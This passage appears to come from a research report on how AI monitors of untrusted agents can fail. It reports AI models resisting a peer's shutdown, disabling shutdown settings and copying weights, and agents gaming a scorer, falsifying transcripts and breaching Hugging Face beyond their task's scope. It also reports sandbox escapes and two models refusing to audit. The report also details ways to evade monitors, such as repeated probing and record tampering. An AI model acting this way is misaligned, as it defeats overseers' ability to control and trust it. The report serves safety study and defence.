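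Training does not require such insight, and it allows far more attempts. Each 300-step run by Lyu and colleagues used 76,800 responses, while the theoretical guarantee for a one-in-a-million weakness no longer holds after about twenty yes-or-no verdicts. A failed attempt only receives a low reward, and no alarm stops the run. Once training has changed the weights, every copy of the model starts with the new behaviour, even if its context is empty.

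Selection, in which a system writes several drafts and keeps the one that scores best, falls between these two cases. With n drafts, selection can raise the probability of any particular output by at most a factor of n, because the output must first appear among the drafts. An exploit that appears once in a million drafts would have at most a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in the best of 100. Training has no such fixed limit and can make a rare behaviour common.

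Wahi notes that when a system stores what it learns in instructions or notes, people can read, compare and undo the changes, whereas changes to weights are hard to interpret. But reading an edit doesn't always reveal its effect, since a small edit to the instructions can change the model's behaviour considerably.

A developer who uses a monitor's verdicts as rewards gives the policy feedback even if no verdict appears in its context. Hiding the monitor's explanations doesn't prevent this. The developer can avoid it by keeping the verdicts out of training.

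That includes less obvious uses of the verdicts, such as filtering training data. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 agent sessions to train the next model, 100 of them contain a harmful action, and the monitor misses 17 of these. If the developer removes the flagged sessions, the training data contains far fewer harmful examples, but all the remaining ones show behaviour that got past the monitor. Training on them could teach the next model the same behaviour.

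A separate evaluator whose verdicts never influence training can reveal when the main judge's scores have stopped reflecting real quality. Mahmoud and colleagues used their three frontier models as this check, and Zhou used a hidden set of correct answers. Hidden answers are safer where they exist, because a trained model can also learn to mislead a separate evaluator. This happened to GPT-OSS-120B in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, even though its verdicts never served as rewards.

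## Experiments on collusion and leniency between models

A judge that yields to an argument or rewards an empty answer does so by mistake, but a monitor could also recognize what is wrong with an action and let it pass anyway. The policy could then succeed on its first attempt, without persuasion or practice, and a limit on alarms would offer no protection because the monitor would not raise any. The experiments closest to this case gave a model a task in which an honest answer would harm another AI agent.

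### Grading a peer that faces shutdown

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model worked for a fictional company on a routine task that involved a second AI agent, its peer. If the model did the task faithfully, the company would shut the peer down or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a model. Nobody asked the model to protect the peer.

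The same team's follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the six tasks in detail.

| Task | What a faithful model would do | What counted as favouring the peer |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the peer's finances | Give the lowest grade, which leads to shutdown | Giving a higher grade |
| Score 20 of the peer's answers | Report a score below the shutdown threshold | Reporting a score above it |
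| Score the answers, with access to the shutdown settings | Leave the settings alone | Switching the shutdown off |
| Score the answers and carry out the shutdown, with or without human review | Behave the same way in both cases | Sparing the peer more often without review |
| Move recent files off an old server | Leave the peer's older weights behind | Copying the weights |
| Clear the old server | Delete the weights | Copying them elsewhere |

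Some models grade generously whether or not anything depends on the grade, so the researchers also ran the grading tasks without mentioning a shutdown and subtracted the rate of inflated grades in those runs. If a model inflated 30% of grades when a shutdown was at stake and 10% when it was not, the measured effect would be 20 percentage points. For changed settings and copied weights, they subtracted nothing and counted the share of all runs in which each occurred.

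All eight models favoured their peers in some way, at rates of up to 99%, a maximum that comes from one combination of model, task and peer. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of runs when its peer had a good record. Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97% of runs. It was the most extreme model overall, showing all four kinds of misconduct in the table: inflated grades, changed settings, different behaviour without review, and copied weights.

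These maximum rates are for changing settings and copying files, which a monitor that can only answer "allow" or "alarm" can't do. Grading is much closer to a monitor's job, and a high rate of tampering doesn't imply an equally high rate of false grades.

The models' written reasoning suggests they often knew the correct answer. Potter and colleagues gave them a scratchpad and told them nobody would monitor it. Gemini 3 Flash weighed scoring accurately against protecting its partner, and Gemini 3 Pro devised technical justifications for marking wrong answers as correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown, and sometimes tried to talk the user out of it. An open refusal is much less dangerous in a monitor than a false "allow", because the developer can see it.

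The prompts may have encouraged some of this behaviour. Kahn describes earlier research by Google DeepMind in which models almost stopped resisting their own shutdown once the prompts no longer stressed the importance of achieving a goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, said that her team's prompts didn't stress this. But the prompts did instruct the models to plan carefully and told them they didn't need permission to complete the task, which could have encouraged them to take the initiative.

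The artificial setting is another possible explanation. The follow-up repeated the two server tasks 100 times each in software that companies use to run agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied its peer's weights. In 16 runs, agents noticed that the supposed weights were almost entirely zeros, and in two of these they found the script that simulated the file's size. The researchers saw no major change in behaviour in these runs.

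### The effect of a remembered relationship

Potter and colleagues varied the information the model had about its peer's past conduct. In the main version, the model retrieved a memory file about 47 rounds of cooperation games that the two agents had supposedly played over four weeks. The file gave the peer a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a cooperative record, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for an uncooperative one. The games were unrelated to the task, so the record was not evidence about the quality of the peer's work.

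Models protected peers more when those peers had a cooperative record, but they also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative. Removing the record should therefore make a monitor less lenient, but not impartial. Knowing that a peer existed was enough to change how some models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of runs on average when it had a peer and 1% when it had none.

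The models had never played these games, but reading an account of a relationship was enough to influence them. A monitor that starts every review with an empty conversation could therefore still be influenced by a project file or log that describes the policy as a reliable colleague. A developer who wants a stateless monitor has to control what the monitor can read about the policy as well as what it remembers.

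A good record can be legitimate evidence that an agent's ambiguous action is harmless. An agent that has handled credentials properly a thousand times is more likely to have a good reason for opening a password file than one with a history of violations. But the developer cannot rely on a good record when the agent is untrusted, because an agent with a hidden aim could behave well until an important opportunity arose.

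### An independent replication

An independent team repeated parts of the study in 2026 with five of the eight models. In most scenarios, it again found that models favoured peers more when those peers had better records. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also failed to reproduce their published results for Gemini 3 Flash when they reran it with the same setup. The replicators suspect that Google had changed the model without changing its name. If so, a developer who tests a monitor for leniency would have to repeat the test whenever the provider updates the model.

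The replication's main text reports 50 runs per combination of model, scenario and record, but an appendix reports 100. A measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points with 50 runs and about 10 with 100. In either case, the direction of the effect is better established than its size. The replication also tested only the behaviours that the original study had found statistically significant, so its results support the strongest findings but don't show how common the behaviour is across all models and tasks.

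The team examined the written reasoning of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, in cases where it protected a peer. In 99% of these cases, the reasoning acknowledged a conflict with the instructions and justified going against them. A small model classified the reasoning, and written reasoning doesn't always reflect what caused an action, but with a rate this high, Kimi K2.5 is unlikely to have simply misunderstood its instructions.

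Misunderstanding may matter more for small models, which developers might choose as monitors because they are cheap. In the Qwen3.5 family, with sizes from 2 to 397 billion parameters, smaller models tended to favour their peers more, although the trend was uneven. The peer's record only sometimes made a difference. The smallest model retrieved its memory in about 46% of runs, and in 99% after the researchers added a reminder. A weak model that copies the wrong file out of confusion counts as protecting its peer, so part of the trend could reflect incompetence.

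Gemini 3 Flash favoured peers more when it reasoned longer, while GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 favoured them less. Post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, also had mixed effects on OLMo-3-7B, a small open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. Between the first and last of three post-training stages, the rate at which it copied weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, but its tendency to behave differently without human review rose from 0.7 to 5.0 percentage points. The sum of all four rates hardly changed, from 16.3 to 15.1, so a developer who tested only for copied weights would have wrongly concluded that training had mostly solved the problem.

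### Loyalty or reluctance to cause harm

These results could mean that AI models are loyal to one another, or that they are reluctant to harm anyone, including an AI agent they have been told about. To distinguish these explanations, the replicators replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and kept the record of past cooperation the same. Across the four models they tested, leniency towards humans and AI agents did not differ significantly.

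This result counts against a special loyalty among AIs, which would predict more leniency towards the AI agent. It does not rule out a modest preference, because 50 runs per condition could easily miss a difference of 10 or 15 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5's refusals also fit the second explanation, since it called the shutdown "unethical" and argued that its peer deserved an appeal. The effect of a cooperative record fits both explanations, because people are also more reluctant to hurt someone who has treated them well.

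Potter and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. They suggest that the models may have overgeneralised the idea of harm, had a genuine motive to preserve other models, played a role, or imitated patterns in their training data. Any of these could produce a false grade, but they have different implications for a monitor.

A monitor loyal to the policy would pass its bad actions whatever an alarm led to. For a monitor that is only reluctant to cause harm, the consequences of an alarm would matter. In auto mode, an alarm blocks one command and the agent tries another route. This hurts nobody, but a harmful action may have real victims, so reluctance to cause harm could even make the monitor stricter. In the experiments, an honest grade ended the peer's existence, while a false one cost a fictional company some money. The results therefore apply best to a monitor that expects its alarm to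 end the policy's operation or lead to its retraining.

Fortune (2026) reports the researchers' warning that agents may become reluctant to recommend shutdowns or flag failures. This could undermine the strict limits on alarms that best protect against repeated probing, because a monitor told that a single alarm will shut the policy down may be less likely to raise one. A developer can avoid this by having separate software count the alarms and apply the limit, without telling the monitor the consequences of its verdict.

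Developers could measure a monitor's leniency by planting known bad actions in its workload and varying only what it reads about the model it monitors or the consequences of an alarm. If the monitor missed 17% of the actions when an alarm blocked one command and 25% when an alarm meant shutdown, the extra 8 percentage points would be due to leniency rather than lack of skill. The same method could show whether reading about past cooperation raises the miss rate.

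### Judges that favour their own writing

A model can also favour another model's work without caring what happens to that model. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than other models'. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes earlier experiments that found this bias across popular models and in varied tasks, such as translation and mathematical reasoning. In those experiments, the bias grew when a model repeatedly refined its own work. This bias may have contributed to the inflated essay scores that Pan and colleagues found when copies of one model wrote and judged the essays.

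A judge may rightly prefer its own answers, since a strong model often writes better ones. To allow for this, *UDA* (2025) compared each model's ratings of its own answers with the ratings that other judges gave them. The difference ranged from −38% to +90% on one benchmark and from −21% to +56% on another, so some models underrated their own work. A developer therefore cannot assume that every judge favours itself, or correct for the bias by subtracting the same amount from every score.

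Models seem to favour their own text partly because they recognise it. Models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 can identify their own text better than chance, and the better a model is at this, the more it tends to favour that text. A familiar style could produce the same pattern without conscious recognition. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tried to reduce this self-preference by changing the style of the answers and the data used late in training.

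*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that telling a judge who wrote an answer can also bias it in either direction. *UDA* describes earlier work in which large models favoured their own answers less when they saw the models' real names, while small models favoured their own more. Hiding the policy's identity is an easy precaution, but it doesn't remove clues to that identity in the text.

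Most of these experiments asked judges to compare or score finished answers, but a monitor has to decide whether an action is permitted. A shell command also shows less of its author's style than an essay does. The risk is probably greatest when the agent and the monitor are from the same model family and the monitor reads the agent's explanations. Auto mode often pairs two Claude models, but its monitor doesn't see the agent's prose, which should limit self-preference as well as persuasion.

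Potter and colleagues' main experiments also paired agents with the same model name, such as two Gemini agents. A monitor from another developer might therefore be less lenient than their rates suggest. However, the agents treated human employees similarly, which suggests that leniency doesn't require a shared identity.

### High prices without an agreement

Two models may also come to cooperate through repeated interaction. The best-studied case comes from economics, where sellers can keep prices high without discussing them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent aimed to maximise its firm's long-run profit. It saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The agents could not communicate, and neither knew that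 its competitor was an AI.

Prices rose above the competitive level in every version of the main experiment. Small changes in the instructions made a large difference. Agents whose instructions repeated the importance of profit earned close to what a monopolist would, and charged more than agents whose instructions mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales. Prices were also high in a later experiment with GPT-5.2.

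The agents' notes suggested they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether this affected their behaviour, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the sessions and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to respond to a competitor's price cut by cutting their own prices over several rounds, and to a price rise by raising them.

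Repetition makes collusion worthwhile because a seller that undercuts the others gains immediately but loses later. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) used a market with four sellers. Each earns about 0.20 per round if all charge the monopoly price and 0.08 if all compete. A seller that undercuts three rivals charging the monopoly price can earn 0.34 in that round.

Suppose the other sellers respond to undercutting by competing in every later round, and let d be the probability that another round follows. Keeping the price high is then worth

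0.20 / (1 − d),

while undercutting is worth

0.34 + 0.08d / (1 − d).

Keeping the price high pays at least as well if

d ≥ (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.34 − 0.08) ≈ 0.54.

This corresponds to an expected length of just over two rounds. The most profitable price cut earns slightly more than 0.34 and raises the threshold to about 0.56. In a single round, d is 0 and undercutting is always more profitable than cooperating. Cooperation therefore depends on the sellers meeting again, noticing what the others did and being able to respond.

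High prices don't prove that sellers cooperate. Some economists have argued that apparent collusion among older learning algorithms arose because the algorithms hadn't explored enough alternatives. In Lee's experiment, four copies of GPT-5-nano set prices above even the monopoly level and earned no more than they would have under competition, which looks more like poor pricing than successful collusion. Fish and colleagues have stronger evidence of collusion, because changing the agents' notes changed the prices they set.

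Other models did much better in Lee's market, where each run lasted 200 rounds. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit available from collusion, four copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72%, and four copies of a small DeepSeek model 24%. Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, while markets that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Using a monitor from a different developer may therefore not be enough to prevent cooperation.

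High prices served the goal that users had given the pricing agents, so the agents were following their instructions even as customers paid more. A monitor that passes a harmful action goes against its instructions and normally gains nothing in return. The pricing experiments show that models can reach a cooperative outcome without communicating when each of them benefits, but not that a monitor would abandon its task to reach one.

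A stateless monitor also cannot sustain such an arrangement, because it cannot recognise that the policy did it a favour earlier or punish the policy for failing to return one. A monitor that remembers past exchanges could do both, if it had a goal the policy could help with. Telling it not to cooperate might not be enough. In a related market experiment that Lee describes, prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did.

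### A supervisor whom the agent can win over

Economists have a theory of what happens when a supervisor does have something to gain. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985; more formal version published in 1986) analyses an organisation with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The owner cannot observe the worker's effort, so the supervisor observes it and reports back. In AI monitoring, the developer is the owner, the monitor is the supervisor and the policy is the worker.

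In his main example, a worker makes parts and an inspector checks a sample for faults. The owner sees only the delivered parts and the inspector's report. If nobody can exchange secret favours, the owner can pay the inspector a fixed wage. The inspector then has no reason to lie, and the owner can base the worker's pay on the report.

Now suppose the owner deducts $10 from the worker's pay for each reported fault, and the worker can secretly reward the inspector. Hiding a fault saves the worker $10, so any favour worth less than that leaves both better off. The owner could pay the inspector $10 for each reported fault to make hiding faults unprofitable. But then a fault no longer costs the pair anything, because the inspector gains what the worker loses. If they have agreed to share their income, the worker has no reason to take care. Tirole concludes that the inspector is useless to the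 owner in this extreme case.

The inspector becomes useful again if the owner later learns something about the true quality of the parts, because the owner can then tie the inspector's pay to that outcome. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, found another limit to Tirole's conclusion. Even reports the owner cannot verify have value when the supervisor and the worker have different information, because that makes it harder for them to agree on a secret deal.

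Because no court will enforce such a deal, the two sides usually have to rely on a continuing relationship. The worker can also check whether the supervisor has kept the deal better than the owner can, because the worker knows how many faults there were and can see whether a deduction followed. A policy likewise knows what it attempted and, if the monitor can block actions, learns whether the attempt got through, while the developer may see only an "allow" that looks like any other.

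Tirole notes that organisations often keep such relationships short for this reason. They move supervisors between posts or hire outside consultants, and journals hide the names of their referees. Organisations also replace a supervisor's discretion with impersonal rules. A developer, for example, could require human approval for every database deletion, so that the monitor has no leniency to offer. This would also stop some legitimate deletions that a monitor with more discretion would have allowed.

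Tirole's supervisor wants income, but a monitoring model has no wage and usually keeps nothing from one review to the next. A policy could offer it something only in special circumstances, such as when copies of the two models sometimes swap roles and each could be lenient to the other. But Tirole's account of favours covers mutual affection and respect as well as bribery, and he says that reluctance to hurt someone face to face matters even in short relationships. What Potter and colleagues observed is much closer to that reluctance than to a bargain, and shortening the relationship would not remove it.

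Planted bad actions could serve as Tirole's later information about quality, because the developer already knows the correct verdict on them. They would reveal leniency only if the monitor could not distinguish them from ordinary work. Potter and colleagues found that models sometimes graded honestly when they expected human review and protected the peer when they expected none, so a monitor that recognised the test could pass it and remain lenient otherwise.

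## Observations from deployed systems

In July 2026, more than a thousand AI agents at OpenAI spent days trying to get past an automated scorer that nobody had told them to attack. The case shows how repeated probing can develop without a plan, unlike in an experiment, where researchers choose the attacking model, its target and the number of tries. However, the scorer was not a trusted model acting as a monitor.

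### Many agents against one scorer

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of hidden data, the flag, as proof. A scoring program then checked the result. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

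OpenAI let three investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research examine the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how, on 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found a way to leave messages for other agents. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

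Cotra told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the agents found a general cheat within four hours. It gave them the correct flag for any task without their having to solve it, and submitting that flag would have earned full marks. But the agents had read a public description of the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the following days they spent trying to make their cheating look legitimate did not improve their scores.

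The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this effort. About 700 agents joined, and they eventually ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as joining to get access to the scorer or information about it, 89 to get solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 to help other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

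### Why the attempts continued

The agents achieved more by sharing what they learned than any of them could alone. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. While the newcomer was active, it issued about 10% of the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

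Some agents with little budget left risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn how the scorer worked. One agent apparently ended its own run with such an experiment, and within minutes other agents were warning against repeating it. A limit on failures per agent would have stopped that agent, but the others would still have learned from its experiment. This is why the theory of adaptive questions counts the verdicts received by everyone who shares what they learn.

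The agents also shared their mistakes. Their false belief about the scorer lasted for days because each agent stopped running once it submitted its answer and never saw the result. Withholding the verdict kept the agents from learning that they already had a working cheat, but they still looked for information about the scorer elsewhere, and that search led them to Hugging Face. A developer who hides a monitor's verdicts therefore also has to protect other sources of the same information, such as the monitor's instructions and records of past reviews.

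Lessons from training may also have carried over, as agents had used a similar message board there since May. OpenAI found that serious forms of unauthorised communication became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. In early July, staff rebuilt the shared service the agents had been using, which erased the messages, but agents were communicating again within a day of the test resuming.

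Most failed attempts had no consequence for the agents beyond the time they took. An internal team noticed some of the activity in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in an ExploitGym run, but they advised that the run did not need to stop. The AI monitors that OpenAI uses elsewhere were not running on these tests.

Nobody had told the agents to attack the scorer or Hugging Face. They had instructions to use only the specified flaw, with a warning that any other approach would fail. Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time took part. A few declined. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did.

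The setting encouraged some of this. The assigned task was hacking, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It had also trained its models to cooperate with other agents in some settings, so an agent may have treated a message from another agent as an instruction. In one exchange OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent told it to.

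### How far the scorer resembles a monitor

The scorer checked for a correct flag, so nobody could have persuaded it or won its loyalty. It also ran only after the work was finished and could not block an action. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how well a trusted model would resist an untrusted one. It is better evidence about two of the other conditions for repeated probing, because lessons spread easily between agents and little stopped them from trying again.

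The scorer the agents imagined was much closer to a monitor, because they thought a model would read the record of their actions. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined expressed a clear interest in tampering with that record. Agents falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The investigators noticed only small, obvious tests, but they could have missed subtler falsifications.

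OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless its graders and monitors use a different record. A monitor can judge only what it is shown, so a policy that could falsify the monitor's record would not need to jailbreak or persuade it.

In their written reasoning, the agents discussed cheating and how to hide it from the scorer, but they rarely seemed to try to hide it from people. After the incident, OpenAI ran its auto-review system, in which a second model reviews an agent's riskier actions, on some of the recorded runs. In these preliminary tests, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI also estimates that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more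 than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

These results suggest that ordinary monitoring would have helped a great deal. But the recorded agents had never encountered these monitors, so they could not respond to them. If a monitor had been blocking their actions, 1,200 cooperating agents might have studied it as persistently as they studied the scorer. However, staff could also have responded to an early alarm by ending the runs before the agents had much to study.

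### AI models as investigators

Wijk and colleagues spent six days investigating at OpenAI. OpenAI defined the dates and questions they could cover, supplied the data and could remove confidential information from their report. They could not run the research model that was mainly responsible for the behaviour. Their scope did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. They estimate that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

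The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the material. The copies made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The investigators never caught them lying but were not confident that they would have noticed. This was a reasonable concern, since experiments have found models protecting other models.

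In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested several models as auditors on transcripts that people had already labelled. When the auditors wrongly flagged 5% of harmless transcripts, the best ones caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task and about 80% of cases in which an agent hid its true ability. Researchers had mostly produced the cases of hidden ability by instructing a model to sabotage its task, so natural cases might be harder or easier to spot. Two newer Claude models refused to audit.

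A 5% false-alarm rate is a serious problem when misbehaviour is rare. If agents hid their ability in 100 of 10,000 transcripts, an auditor with these error rates would catch 80 of them but also flag 495 harmless transcripts, so only about one flag in seven would be correct. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not when nearly every case must be caught.

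### An AI manager in an office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a more ordinary case of one model overseeing another. In the experiment, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's offices, choosing products, setting prices and dealing with customers. In the first phase it lost money, partly because it kept giving discounts to employees who asked for them. For the second phase, Anthropic added a manager model called Seymour Cash, which set targets and had to approve financial decisions.

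After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items fell by half. But the manager also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which both gave up all the revenue from a sale. It approved about 89% of the shopkeeper's requests for lenient treatment of customers and refused more than a hundred. Human users of Claude Code approved 93% of permission requests before auto mode.

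Many of the requests may have deserved approval, so neither approval rate measures how often the manager approved requests it should have denied. Anthropic nevertheless judged that the manager had not helped much and that the shop may have started to make money in spite of it. The business had also received better tools and newer models, so the change in profits cannot show whether the manager helped.

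Both agents used the same model, and Anthropic thinks this is why the manager missed many of the same problems as the shopkeeper. In one case, both were ready to agree to a contract that US law prohibits, until an employee pointed out the problem. A second review adds little if both reviewers make the same mistakes. Fixed procedures, such as requiring the shopkeeper to check prices and delivery times before replying to a customer, worked better.

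Customers pressured the shopkeeper, which then asked its manager to approve exceptions. The shopkeeper was not trying to deceive the manager. A monitor can therefore face manipulation that began with somebody else, even if the model it monitors is only trying to be helpful. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful. If so, a developer may need to train or instruct a monitor differently from an assistant.

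Anthropic's employees also probed the shop repeatedly for months, could see the results, and risked nothing worse than a refusal. The shopkeeper became better at resisting requests for discounts, partly because its instructions improved and partly because employees grew tired of asking and moved on to other tricks. When Anthropic handed the shop to Wall Street Journal reporters, they found new ways to get free goods. Successful attacks can therefore become less frequent because the attackers lose interest, whereas an automated policy might never stop probing.

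Larger businesses have since adopted similar structures. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, runs shops in which a lead agent directs other agents that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries. A lead agent has to get the work done as well as supervise it, so unlike a separate monitor, it has a reason to approve doubtful actions.

### How often models overstep limits

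Single incidents don't show how often a model would break a rule, so developers also test this directly. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's test of whether agents stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks they can reach. Each agent gets a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside that would help it finish, but nobody tells it to leave.

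*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test that covers more than 1,700 scenarios and runs models without the safeguards of Anthropic's products. The test counts reaching outside separately from misaligned use, in which the agent uses what it finds there without reasonable authorisation. According to the report, Claude Mythos 5 showed misaligned use in 25.8% of cases and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. The rate was between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, but these newer models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios.

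This suggests that the newer models are much less likely to misuse what they find but still often test the limits of their environment. That testing also matters for repeated probing, because an agent that regularly tries what it can reach will discover weaknesses even if it rarely exploits them, and a less careful agent that reads its notes could use what it found.

Attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96% when the models were told what kind of sandbox they were in, what they could access and when to stop. When Anthropic combined such instructions with auto mode and a tool for reporting weaknesses, misaligned use fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. Some of the original behaviour may therefore have come from unclear rules rather than a settled intention to break them.

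The improvement may also partly reflect the models' ability to recognise a test. In Anthropic's separate behavioural audits, Mythos 5.2 appeared to suspect a test and let this affect a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company published little about how such suspicion changes the model's behaviour. If Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it suspects a test, its low rate understates the rate outside tests.

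Anthropic also used the sandbox test to check auto mode's monitor. *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) reports that the monitor blocked 96% to 100% of the misaligned cases when Anthropic replayed them. The monitor caught a smaller share, 83%, of the 52 real cases of overreach that Anthropic had collected earlier. Leaving a sandbox may be easier to recognise than exceeding a user's consent, and Anthropic had used the test to tune the monitor.

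In a replay, a blocked agent cannot try something else. Even with a 4% miss rate, an agent would have a 56% chance of succeeding before its twentieth block if its attempts were independent. A live test in which blocked agents could continue would be much more informative about repeated probing.

Rates from other settings vary widely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise. That is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 35%. The testers had given the model internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. By contrast, in a report covering Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and these were aimed at finishing the user's task.

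One of these percentages is a share of whole runs of a difficult exercise, while the other is a share of individual responses, and in most of those the model presumably had no reason to misbehave. A rate of 0.01% would still mean 1,000 cases in every ten million responses. That rate includes only what the monitoring detected, so it would leave out any action that misled the monitor.

### What incident reports leave out

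Reports of successful attacks rarely include the number of failed attempts. Ten known successes could come from 20 attempts or from 20,000, a success rate of 50% or 0.05%. One public effort to attack AI models gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks, which proved that weaknesses were plentiful, but that number alone is not enough to calculate the chance that a single attempt works.

A monitor's log shows which attempts raised an alarm, but it records a successful attempt like any other approved action. Incident reports cover some of the successful attempts, mainly those that caused visible trouble. A bad action that the monitor approved and nobody later noticed isn't identified as bad in either source. An untrusted AI that misled its monitor without causing obvious damage would produce this outcome.

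Even serious cases can go unnoticed for a long time. At OpenAI, the first message between agents dates from 12 May, but the company did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar delay. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during tests. It later found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts the scan had missed.

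The known cases are also unusual because the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI all happened during cybersecurity tests. Developers or testers had switched off some safeguards, and the models were supposed to attack something. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Ordinary use may therefore produce far fewer incidents. But investigators have looked hardest at cybersecurity tests, so similar behaviour elsewhere could more easily go unreported.

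After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four cases and no others of similar severity. This makes it less likely that the company overlooked another breach of that kind, but the search would have missed an agent that misled its monitor without going online.

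## Attack-and-defence studies on keeping a record of queries

Repeated attempts can't wear down a monitor that keeps no memory of earlier exchanges, but such a monitor also can't distinguish an agent's hundredth attempt at something from its first. Security researchers have studied a similar problem in image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. An attacker can often make a classifier give a wrong answer by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. If the attacker sees only the classifier's answers, they have to find such a change by trial and error.

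### The trail left by trial and error

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, argued that this search makes the attacker detectable. Each query (a picture submitted to the classifier) differs only slightly from earlier ones, because the attacker needs to learn what a small change does. Most ordinary users send unrelated pictures. The researchers therefore built a stateful detector, which keeps a record of queries and checks whether the same user has sent too many similar pictures, rather than whether a single picture looks suspicious.

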